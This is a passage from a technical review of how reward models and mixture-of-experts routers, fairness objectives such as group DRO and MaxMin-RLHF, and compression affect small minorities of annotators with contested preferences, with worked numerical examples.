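When each comparison goes to one expert, the majority comparisons sent to the blunt expert pull it towards reassurance, and no other expert can correct its predictions. In a mixture, the majority's other experts can compensate by favouring the reassuring answer more strongly than the majority does. This compensation is limited if the mixture combines probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but not if it combines scores, though a penalty on large scores would limit it again. With two experts and combined scores, the reassuring expert needs a margin of about 6.2 to keep the majority's combined margin at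 the correct 2.2.

These are the best predictions each design permits, and the training dynamics described earlier may prevent a model from reaching them. They also depend on the router receiving the annotator's identity. If it receives only the prompt, the best prediction in every cell of the last three columns is 14%, the blunt answer's share of all choices.

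## What the experts in reward models learn

A mixture can serve the 50 only if its router can distinguish them from the 950. Most published mixtures for preference data can't do this because the router's only input is the prompt. Their experts can specialize by topic, with one for medicine and another for recipes, but they can't separate people who disagree about the same medical pair.

### What the routers read

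*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) brought mixtures of experts into reward modelling. Its router, trained beforehand and then frozen, sorts inputs into five tasks, such as role-play and text creation. Within each task, separate experts score capabilities such as readability and logic. A model trained on role-play alone predicted 56.7% of role-play choices, while one also trained on chitchat and text creation predicted 52.0%, which supports separating the tasks. The design did not model disagreement between annotators. Two annotators judged each item, agreed 74% of the time on average, and settled their differences by discussion before training.

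Later designs differ mainly in what they add to the prompt. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, gives the router extra context where it exists. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) gives the router the annotator's identity and demographics, although its model predicts ratings of single texts instead of comparisons. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) studies language models whose input contains a description of what the user wants.

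| Source | What the router reads | What the experts can divide |
|---|---|---|
| Quan | The input, sorted into five tasks | Tasks |
| Shen and colleagues, first stage | Prompt | Topics |
| Shen and colleagues, second stage | Prompt and added context | Topics, and people whose context differs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Prompt, with context if available | The same |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompt | Topics |
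| *PrefMoE* | The movements that annotators judge | Kinds of movement |
| Xu and colleagues | Text, annotator and demographics | Topics and people |
| Islam and colleagues | Tokens, including the stated preference | Topics and stated preferences |

The theorem in MiCRo about the irreducible error of a single model shows what a prompt-only router gives up. For K groups, Shen and colleagues prove that

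loss ≥ 2ρK × Var(p₁, …, p_K) + H

Here p_k is the average probability that group k prefers the first answer, and the variance weights every group equally. ρ is a lower limit on every group's share of the population, and H is the loss that would remain even if the model were given each person's group. In the medical pair, if everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and their variance is 0.16. With ρ = 0.05, the bound implies that the extra loss is at least 0.032 nats, less than half of the 0.080 calculated earlier. For two equal groups, the bound is much closer to the actual extra loss, at 0.32 nats compared with 0.37. The bound shrinks as the smallest group gets smaller, because the loss is averaged over everyone.

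The bound is useful only when the order of the answers is fixed. If the order within each pair is random, every group prefers the first answer half the time on average, so the variance is zero even though the groups still disagree.

The proof assumes nothing about the single model except that it makes the same prediction for every group. A mixture with a prompt-only router also makes the same prediction for every group, so the bound applies to MiCRo's own first stage. The bound can stop applying only in the second stage, when the router receives context.

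### Equal weights and opposed experts

In its first stage, MiCRo minimises the following loss for each comparison:

−ln Σ w_k(x) σ(m_k) + α Σ w_k(x) ln w_k(x)

Here w_k(x) is the weight the router gives expert k for prompt x, m_k is that expert's margin in favour of the chosen answer, and α is 0.5. The second term is lowest when all experts have equal weights, so it pushes the router towards equal weights on every prompt, whereas ordinary load balancing only encourages equal use on average. With two experts, sending each prompt entirely to one of them raises the loss by 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 nats per comparison, relative to equal weights. Even if the router could recognise the 50, separating them would gain only 0.08.

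Equal weights also limit what an expert can learn about a rare preference. If everyone chooses consistently, the mixture fits the medical pair when its experts give the blunt answer an average probability of 5%. With K experts, one expert can give it a probability of at most K × 5%, and only if all the others give it zero. This limit is 10% with two experts and 50% with ten, so an expert can favour the blunt answer only if there are more than ten. Mistakes by the majority would loosen the limit, because they add blunt choices. Zhou and colleagues keep the weights exactly equal in their first stage and use eight experts, so their limit is 40%.

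Both teams still obtained experts with opposed preferences, because they trained on evenly divided data. In the RPR dataset, each pair of answers comes with two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, that favour different answers. Shen and colleagues mixed these comparisons without telling the model which criterion applied. One of their ten experts chose correctly on 100% of the test pairs judged for clarity and 33% of those judged for creativity. Another scored 28% on clarity and 90% on creativity. Zhou and colleagues' eight experts also split into groups with opposed preferences on RPR. A mixture can separate opposed criteria without labels when each has a large share of the data, but neither experiment tested a criterion with a share of 5%.

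The PRISM method adds an estimate of uncertainty. Each expert gives an answer a mean score and a variance, and the probability of a choice is approximately

σ(m/S), where S = √(1 + (π/8)s²)

Here m is the difference between the mean scores, and s² is the sum of the two variances. When a label contradicts an expert, training raises the variance, which scales down the effect of later labels on the margin by a factor of 1/S. Zhou and colleagues argue that this protects specialised experts from ambiguous data.

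The factor 1/S would not protect an expert that leans towards blunt answers. The variance depends on the texts, not on who is judging them, so the factor weakens the majority's and the minority's comparisons equally, and the majority still has 19 times as much influence at the start. The method was slightly more accurate overall than MiCRo, with 83.2% against 82.2% on RPR and 79.1% against 78.3% on HelpSteer2.

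### Routing to an expert that exists

With the experts frozen, MiCRo's second stage first calculates target weights for each example:

new weight of expert k ∝ old weight × exp(−loss of expert k / τ)

It then trains the router to predict these targets from the prompt and context. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower, so small differences in loss change the targets sharply. A blunt expert with a weight of only 5% can overcome the 19-to-1 disadvantage if its loss on an example is lower by just 0.001 × ln 19, or about 0.003 nats. A low starting weight therefore matters little, as long as the expert exists and the context shows who wants it. A mistaken label can shift the target just as far in the wrong direction.

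Routing still lost much of what the experts had learned. On RPR, the best expert for each criterion was right 92.1% of the time on average, while the routed model reached 82.2% with 50 examples per criterion. Part of this gap arises because the researchers used the test data to pick the best experts. But on creativity, the best expert scored 90%, the routed model 63% and an ordinary reward model 68%. Tripling the examples raised the routed model's score only to 67%.

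The context in these tests was a written criterion, such as a request for a technically accurate explanation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets contain detailed information about real users, and that real users often don't state their intentions.

### More annotators, but no annotator labels

*PrefMoE* used comparisons of simulated robot movements from up to 100 real annotators, but its router is not given the annotators' identities. The paper describes its test of load balancing in one sentence. Without the load-balancing penalty, one expert came to dominate within 1,000 of the planned 10,000 passes through the data.

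A very weak penalty was enough to prevent this. With a weight of 0.01 and four experts, complete collapse adds only 0.0075 to the loss. Giving a 5% group its own expert and spreading the majority evenly over the other three would add about 0.0005, far less than the gain of 0.008 from recognising the 50 when one comparison in ten concerns directness. In this design, a small group is held back by the router's input rather than by load balancing.

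The mixture worked better than a single expert with a varied pool of annotators. On six locomotion tasks, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. When the pool grew from 10 to 100 annotators with the number of comparisons fixed, the four-expert model's score barely changed, while the single-expert model's fell. *PrefMoE* attributes this to the router assigning new preferences to underused experts. But a router that receives only movements as input cannot distinguish between two annotators who disagree about the same movement.

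Another of its experiments points to a different explanation. After the researchers randomly reversed a further 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score and the single-expert model kept 74%. Random reversals don't reflect any annotator's preferences, so the mixture seems to tolerate conflicting labels of any kind. The scores also measure a robot's task performance, which could improve even if the model ignored every dissenting annotator.

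### An audit of the experts

To examine directly what such experts learn, Wang and colleagues trained three mixtures on the same data, each on top of the same frozen language model. One was an ordinary mixture, one was MiCRo, and the third, which they call sparse, had three extra loss terms. Two of these terms reward balanced use and decisive routing, as described in the previous section. The third, a diversity term, is the average squared correlation between the experts' margins. The router in each mixture read only the prompt.

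The first test used SHP, a dataset of answers from Reddit forums. The researchers grouped the questions into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. Each model had five experts and received no category labels. The researchers named each expert after the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the highest weight. Purity is the share of the expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to that category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all experts on it.

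| Average of three runs | Ordinary | MiCRo | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy per prompt, share of maximum | 99.6% | 100.0% | 15.7% |
| Correlation between experts' margins | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation, in points | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

MiCRo's uniform routing is expected because its loss includes a term that favors equal weights on every prompt. The ordinary mixture routed almost as uniformly without such a term, although the researchers added random noise to the router to prevent collapse.

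The sparse model's experts were much more distinct, but the model was two to three points less accurate. In one run, its accuracy was 7.1 points lower than a single reward model's on academic questions and 4.4 points lower on professional ones, but only 0.4 points lower on cooking and 0.8 points higher on fiction. The biggest drops were in the two largest categories, where the router often gave most weight to an expert other than the best one. Even the smallest category, fiction, made up 16% of the test set.

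The same pattern appeared on a larger and more varied dataset, preference-700K, with 20 experts. The sparse model's experts were 15.1 points more accurate than the average expert on the prompts most strongly routed to them. This advantage was below 0.1 points in the other two mixtures. A language model described the sparse experts as handling competition mathematics, code, text summaries and similar requests. Some experts overlapped heavily. Three handled requests for harmful content, and the weights of two of these correlated at 0.96 across prompts.

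Changing the weights on the experts also changed predictions in the ways the descriptions implied. In a mixture trained on RPR, giving full weight to the expert associated with a criterion corrected more than 60% of the errors on that criterion. The experts therefore had real and different functions, but the categories they recovered were topics and tasks because of what the router takes as input.

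### What balancing does on its own

To separate the effects of the three terms, Wang and colleagues trained 27 versions on SHP, once each. These six show the main differences:

| Terms added | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average use | Correlation | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.3% | 0.56 | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| Balance | 100% | 100% | 0.49 | 43.2% | −0.3 |
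| Decisive routing | 0% | 0% | 0.74 | 54.8% | −0.6 |
| Balance and diversity | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 49.2% | −0.1 |
| Balance and decisive routing | 8.7% | 98.4% | 0.78 | 43.2% | 0.1 |
| All three | 20.0% | 98.6% | 0.01 | 85.6% | 5.8 |

The load-balancing term alone spread every prompt evenly over all five experts. Its purity of 43.2% is close to what random prompts would give, since academic questions make up 41% of the test set. The version with no extra terms scored 74.4%, but purity varies a lot between runs, and the same kind of model averaged 60.8% in the main test. The ablation therefore shows that load balancing alone failed to create specialisation, but it doesn't prove that load balancing destroyed it.

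With only the term for decisive routing, the model sent everything to one expert. Adding the balance term made it use its experts equally while still choosing firmly between them, but the experts scored answers in much the same way. They became distinct only when the researchers also added the diversity term. Doubling the balance term's weight, with the other two unchanged, lowered purity from 85.6% to 67.2%.

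High purity can also be misleading. The highest value among the 27 versions, 92.0%, came from a model that had collapsed to little more than one expert. This is possible because purity depends only on the prompts where an expert gets its largest weights, and those weights can all be tiny.

The diversity term could work against a small group even if the router could identify its members, because the term favours experts that differ on everything, while the 50 need an expert that differs from the majority's on only one issue. The two medical groups agree about accuracy and clarity, so an expert for each should give similar margins on most pairs. Suppose nine comparisons in ten concern shared judgements, and both experts give the same margins on these, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. On the tenth, their margins are 2.2 in opposite directions. If the majority makes 95% of the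 choices, the correlation between the experts is about 0.7. At the weight of 2.0 that Wang and colleagues used, the penalty for a two-expert model is about 1.0, compared with a gain of 0.008 from separating the groups.

### Giving each user a router

A prompt-only router can still serve different people if each of them has her own copy. Wang and colleagues tested the equivalent of this with seven RPR criteria. They froze the experts and refitted the router to 50 examples of one criterion at a time. The table gives average accuracy before and after:

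| Training data and base model | Ordinary | MiCRo | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| preference-700K, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% → 53.5% | 43.9% → 53.3% | 46.3% → 72.1% |
| preference-700K, 8 billion parameters | 44.4% → 65.9% | 43.7% → 46.7% | 44.1% → 80.2% |
| LMArena, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% → 78.7% | 61.2% → 76.4% | 57.4% → 79.2% |

In the main experiment (the first row), the sparse model gained 25.8 points and the ordinary mixture gained 9.6. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points. But the sparse model's advantage depended on the training data. After training on LMArena, a collection of chatbot comparisons, it finished only half a point ahead of the ordinary mixture. HyRe, a method that reweights a set of 20 reward models, scored slightly higher than both, at 80.0%.

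The most relevant criteria for a minority are those on which the model initially preferred the wrong answer. On linguistic creativity, the sparse and the ordinary mixture both began at 31% accuracy. Fifty examples raised the sparse model to 74% but the ordinary one only to 42%, still worse than guessing. The two models differed only in their loss terms, so how developers train the experts can determine whether a user can later recover a preference that the model doesn't follow by default.

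This evidence concerns criteria rather than rare groups of people. Wang and colleagues also simulated five users. For these users, the sparse model gained 2.5 points, while the ordinary mixture lost 0.7 and MiCRo lost 0.9. But a single reward model with no adaptation already predicted 87% to 95% of each user's choices, so none of the five held a minority preference.

### Routers that know about the person

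Experts can specialize by preference when the input states the preference. Islam and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on questions preceded by a description of the user's wishes, such as the desired style or the reader's background knowledge. In two of the three, more than 80% of the internal features specific to the fine-tuned model responded mainly to the description, and different features were associated with different experts. The models improved less on tests in which they had to infer preferences from a user's history.

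Load balancing during the original training discourages specialisation, so Islam and colleagues first retrained only the routers and then fine-tuned the experts that the routers selected most often. This could exclude a rare preference, because an expert that the router selects for only 5% of the examples will seldom be among the most used and so will usually stay frozen.

Xu and colleagues' model comes closest to dividing annotators among its experts. Its router takes as input the text and learned embeddings of the annotator and of attributes such as age and race. The model has as many experts as there are demographic groups and uses two or three for each rating. Its loss favors roughly even use of the experts and differences between them.

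They tested it on five datasets of human ratings and measured the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. On toxicity, the largest dataset, their model had the smallest error for every demographic attribute. On offensiveness it was best for every attribute except race, and on doctor-patient communication it was best or tied for best on every attribute. On conversation safety, where demographics hardly predicted the ratings, a fine-tuned language model without this routing did better than theirs. Jury learning, an earlier method that feeds the same kinds of information into a single network, did much worse than their model on toxicity. This is some evidence for routing by person, although the two models also differ in other ways.

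The comparison is less informative about small groups because it averages the error over everyone within an attribute. A low error for race could hide a high one for a small racial group. There is also little data on such groups. The toxicity dataset has 17,172 annotators in 2,535 combinations of attributes, an average of fewer than seven per combination. To fill such gaps, Xu and colleagues had a language model rate items as if it were a person with a given background. The generated ratings agreed only moderately with real ones, and the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset.

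Demographics would not distinguish the 50 if they are spread evenly across ages and races, because every group would then contain the same 5%. Individual embeddings still could, but only for annotators whose ratings were in the training data. In the toxicity data, the overlap between training and test annotators was 40%.

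## Small groups in fairness research, and training objectives that protect them

Fairness researchers have long measured how models treat groups that are rare in the training data, such as blond men in photographs or speakers of small languages. Their results show how limited model capacity can affect these groups. Other researchers have since adapted some training objectives from fairness research to preference data.

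### Compression and rare groups

Developers shrink a network by pruning it, which removes weights, or quantising it, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that pruned image classifiers can match the original's overall accuracy but behave very differently on a small subset of images.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked for rare groups in that subset. They trained classifiers to detect blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and by 6% for women. They conclude that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

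The 50% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the model calls blond. Men without blond hair are common in the data, and their error rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%. Errors on blond men, the rarest group, count as false negatives. The model missed 63% of blond men before pruning and 68% after, while the figure for blond women rose from 19% to 27%. The conclusion is better supported by the finding that rare attributes were overrepresented among the images whose predicted label changed after pruning.

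The damage is also partly avoidable. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers can remove up to 90% of a network's weights without making it more biased if they prune and retrain it suitably.

Recent work on language models mostly concerns quantisation. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, stored two models of about 3 billion parameters at three bits per weight. Perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections trained for each language, which added 0.12% to the parameters, recovered 70% to 83% of the lost perplexity for languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, found that even at four bits, small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models failed to produce valid answers in some low-resource languages and non-Latin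 scripts.

The text used to calibrate the rounding of the weights also matters. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a multilingual sample gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra harm to other languages in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model calibrated on English, perhaps because larger models have spare capacity. None of these studies compressed a reward model, so the risk to rare preferences is inferred from results on rare images and languages.

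### When a badly served group leaves

A small group can also shrink because the model serves it badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models a system in which users with higher loss are more likely to leave, and developers retrain the model on those who remain.

Suppose the 950 in the majority and the 50 in the minority use a chatbot whose reward model gives everyone the same scores, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. The average loss on the medical pair is 0.33 for the majority and 1.78 for the minority. Under e^(−loss), one of the retention functions used in the paper, 72% of the majority and 17% of the minority would return. The minority would then make up 1.2% of returning users instead of 5%, and the next model would fit the minority even less well.

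The proposed remedy minimises the loss on the worst-case reweighting of the data and needs no group labels. The developer specifies only the smallest share α that a group might have, which sets how far the reweighting may go:

r = (1/α − 1)²

This limit is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for one of 5%. But without labels, the method cannot distinguish a neglected group from a set of mistakes. Of the 140 blunt choices in the example, 45 come from the minority and 95 are majority errors. This objective would emphasise all of these high-loss comparisons, which the noise filters described earlier would discard.

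### Faces in a mixture of experts

In *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, Hwang (2026) tested whether experts help rare groups in CelebA. The model has four experts, and all of them contribute to every prediction. The table gives the accuracy gap between men and women, or between younger and older people, in percentage points. Hwang calculated each gap separately for people with and without the attribute, then averaged the two.

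| Attribute and groups | Single network | Four experts | Four experts with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 27.8 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Attractive, by age | 16.8 | 22.4 | 8.3 |
| Big nose, by sex | 17.6 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| Big nose, by age | 14.7 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

Adding experts halved one gap, widened another by a third and barely changed the other two. The results have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

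The first remedy weights each image by the inverse of its subgroup's size, where a subgroup is a combination such as "attractive men". For attractiveness by sex, it cut the gap from 13.3 to 4.2 points and lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 79.6%. Adding the second remedy, a penalty on the router, reduced the gap only to 4.1 points and raised accuracy to 80.0%, so nearly all the improvement in fairness came from reweighting. Accuracy fell more for big noses, from about 84% to between 80% and 81% with both remedies.

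The router penalty works like the term in MiCRo's first-stage loss that favours equal weights on every prompt. It applies to each image separately, whereas load balancing concerns the average use of experts over a batch. For each image, training subtracts λ times the entropy of the router's weights from the loss. With four experts, sending an image to only one therefore makes this term λ ln 4 (about 1.39λ) higher than equal weights would, even if the router uses all four equally often overall.

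This pressure is reasonable for faces. Hwang treats any link between routing and a person's sex as a bias to remove, because sex should not determine the predicted label. With the medical annotators, however, the router can serve the 50 only if its weights depend on who is judging.

The analogy between demographic accuracy and preferences fails when groups disagree about the same item. CelebA has one label per photograph, even for attractiveness, on which people disagree. A model can therefore match the labels for men and women at the same time, and giving a rare group extra weight doesn't require the model to contradict anyone else's label. In a contested comparison, two groups give opposite labels to the same text, so extra weight on one group makes a single reward function less accurate for the other.

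### Training on the worst group's loss

Instead of choosing fixed weights, a developer can minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over the model: max over groups g of L_g

L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training minimises a weighted sum Σ α_g L_g and keeps shifting the weights α_g towards the group with the higher loss.

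Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective fails in large networks trained in the usual way. Such a network can fit every training example, so every group's training loss approaches zero. The objective then has almost no differences between groups to reduce, even if the network predicts new examples from one group badly. Combining the objective with a strong penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

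The next table applies the objective to the medical pair. The last two rows reuse the earlier example in which the minority has its own offset and a ridge penalty of c = 0.01 keeps that offset small. The correct prediction is 90% in both columns.

| Model and objective | Majority member chooses the reassuring answer | Minority member chooses the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone, average loss | 86% | 14% |
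| Same score for everyone, worst group's loss | 50% | 50% |
| Score depends on the user, average loss | 90% | 48% |
| Score depends on the user, worst group's loss | 90% | 86% |

The fairest solution is a tie if everyone gets the same score, which represents neither preference, but if the score can depend on the user, the objective largely overcomes the penalty that limited how well the model learned the minority's preference. The majority loses nothing in this example only because the shared part of the model is fixed, whereas in a real network the two groups share most of the parameters.

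Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built the objective into DPO. They add the user's group to the prompt and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a random comparison. Its group supplies N_g of the N comparisons.
2. Multiply that group's weight α_g by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), then rescale all the weights so that they add to 1.
3. Update the chatbot on this comparison, multiplying the gradient by α_g × N/N_g.

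The factor N/N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws a small group. Suppose the two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.33 and 0.73, as in the third row of the table. With η = 0.01, the minority's weight reaches about 88% after 500 steps, and one minority comparison then has roughly 140 times the influence of a majority comparison. If each of the 50 minority annotators supplied one comparison, five mistakes among them would count as much as about 700 majority comparisons.

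In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than standard training. Its advantage over weighting by inverse group size was small when the groups differed only in size and large when one was also harder to learn.

The researchers also trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the method seems to have helped groups that were hard to fit rather than small ones.

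The survey experiment does not test minority preferences within a country. For each question, Ramesh and colleagues used the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. Someone in Egypt who chose a less popular option therefore had no influence on the training data. The same would happen to the 50 if a developer grouped annotators by nationality and 5% of the annotators in each country preferred blunt answers.

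Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They offer a parameter for trading conservatism against average performance but leave open how to set it.

### Training a chatbot for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* first learns a reward function r_u for each group, then trains one chatbot π to maximise the lowest group's average reward:

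maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The case for separate reward functions rests partly on a test with users simulated by GPT-4. When two groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one. Most of that drop had already occurred at a ratio of two to one, where accuracy for the smaller group was 49%.

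The paper also proves a lower bound on how badly RLHF with a single reward function serves a group. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is now the group's share. This factor is 0.95 for a 5% group and 0.99 for a 1% group, so for small groups the bound depends mainly on how unusual their preferences are.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original chatbot's when judging by each group's preferences. Where a single reward function was trained on unequal groups, the first group is the majority.

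| Test | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The comparison with the last column favors the method, because the method appears to have learned its reward functions from equally large groups. Its lead for the second group over a single reward function trained on equal groups was 2 to 8 points, which is one to four answers, since each test had only 50 prompts. The algorithm successfully sorted users into groups, but those groups were also equal in size, so this result does not show that it would find a 5% group.

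Max-min training works best when a single answer can suit everyone. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The max-min chatbot wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

The medical groups prefer opposite answers. Suppose a user gains 1 from the answer she prefers and 0 from the other. If we ignore the KL penalty, the max-min chatbot gives each answer half the time, so every user gets her preferred answer 50% of the time. Always giving the reassuring answer would give 95% of users the one they prefer. If a balanced answer were worth 0.7 to both groups, max-min training would choose it, but training for the average would still choose the reassuring answer, which is worth 0.95 on average.

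The method also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices do not provide. Adding ten points to all of the minority's scores would not change the differences between them, but it would make the majority look worse off, so the chatbot would learn to serve the majority. Developers need to set a common zero and scale, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original chatbot. *MPO* (2025) objects on practical grounds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that several reward models are expensive.

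### Adjusting the baseline and the reference model

Two other methods change what the chatbot's answers are measured against. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modified GRPO, which writes several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The personalised version, P-GRPO, instead uses the running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all rewards so far for users with similar preferences:

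advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

Suppose rewards for one cluster of users average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all the answers to a new prompt score about 0.5. GRPO discourages the half that score slightly below 0.5. P-GRPO encourages every answer, with an advantage of about 1, because they are all better than usual for these users.

The paper instead attributes the benefit to P-GRPO correcting an imbalance in GRPO's average training signals. If a chatbot satisfies three groups 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, those signals are 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. But P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers for these rates, so any improvement must come from something else, such as differences between prompts.

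The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The model had to pick the film a user watched next, and the researchers clustered users by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

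P-GRPO clearly improved accuracy over GRPO but narrowed the gap by only about a point. VPL was nearly as accurate on average, but its gap was twice as large, another sign that averages can hide uneven performance. P-GRPO's gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random. Using very fine clusters also hurt performance, because each cluster had too few examples for a reliable mean and standard deviation.

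Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reference model in the KL penalty. They start with two copies of a model that predicts how users will rate emotional support. They assign each user to the copy that gives that user's conversations a higher probability, train each copy on its assigned users, and repeat both steps. The two copies then serve as separate reference models, so the penalty no longer pulls everyone towards the majority's behaviour.

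On a validation set, the clustering raised the F1 score for predicting the minority's low ratings from 0.29 to 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.46 for the minority's high ratings and from 0.21 to 0.08 for the majority's low ratings. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the copies as reference models raised average F1 from 0.55 to 0.61 in one version and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.59 in another.

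This study uses "minority" differently, to mean users who gave high ratings at most 60% of the time. They accounted for 18.6% of conversations. Both they and the other users rated emotional responses higher than practical ones, so the two groups differed more in strictness than in what they liked. A model can predict strict users' ratings better by expecting low ones, without getting better at predicting which of two answers they prefer.

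### Requiring equal accuracy

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add fairness constraints to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, q_i is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers chosen by demographic group i, and training requires

|q_i − q_j| ≤ γ

for every pair of groups. Training raises the penalty on a constraint for as long as the model violates it.

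The constraint requires both groups to have equal accuracy, but that accuracy can be poor. On the medical pair, a single reward function meets the constraint exactly only with a margin of zero, when q is 50% for both groups. A conditional model that gives both groups 90% also meets it. Since both solutions satisfy the constraint, the loss has to move the model toward the more accurate one.

The method's guarantee is also weakest for small groups, because it includes an error term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group. That term is 4.4 times as large when the smallest group has 50 members as when it has 950. The method also needs demographic labels, which may not identify the group of 50.

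*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) uses an even more distant definition of fairness, in which a reward model is fair if its average score is about the same on prompts from different social groups. A developer could meet this definition by adding a constant to every score on one group's prompts, which would not change the margin between any two responses to the same prompt.

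### Protecting the worst expert

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, applies group DRO to language models without group labels by treating each expert as a group. In every layer, training tries to reduce

max over experts i of R_i

R_i is the part of the loss attributed to expert i. Each token adds to R_i in proportion to the router's weight on that expert and the size of the expert's output.

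In a model with 746 million parameters, the method lowered the worst expert's loss by 2.05% and left the average almost unchanged. It also made routing mistakes slightly less harmful. When the researchers deliberately sent tokens to middle-ranked experts, the loss rose by a factor of 2.22, compared with 2.27 without the method. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven standard tests rose from 66.3% to 67.7%.

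The method would not necessarily help the worst-off people. The paper divides each expert's attributed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so a rarely used expert has a low R_i even if it predicts badly. Suppose the 950 and the 50 each have their own expert, with average losses of 0.33 and 0.73 and outputs of equal size. The attributed losses are then 0.95 × 0.33 ≈ 0.31 and 0.05 × 0.73 ≈ 0.04, so the method would give more weight to the majority's expert.

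Dividing by each expert's own number of inputs would fix this case, but it would not help if the router spread the 50 evenly over all the experts. Every expert would then have the same loss, so no weighting of experts could favour the minority. The paper lists strongly imbalanced training data and rare domains as untested.

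## Tests that show whether a preference was learned, absorbed or erased

If a group supplies 5% of the test comparisons and a reward model's accuracy for that group drops from 75% to 50%, the model's overall accuracy drops by only 1.25 points (0.05 × 25). A developer could easily mistake that for random variation between training runs, even though the model now predicts the group's choices no better than chance.

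Measuring the group's accuracy separately takes a good deal of data. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points, the developer needs up to

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

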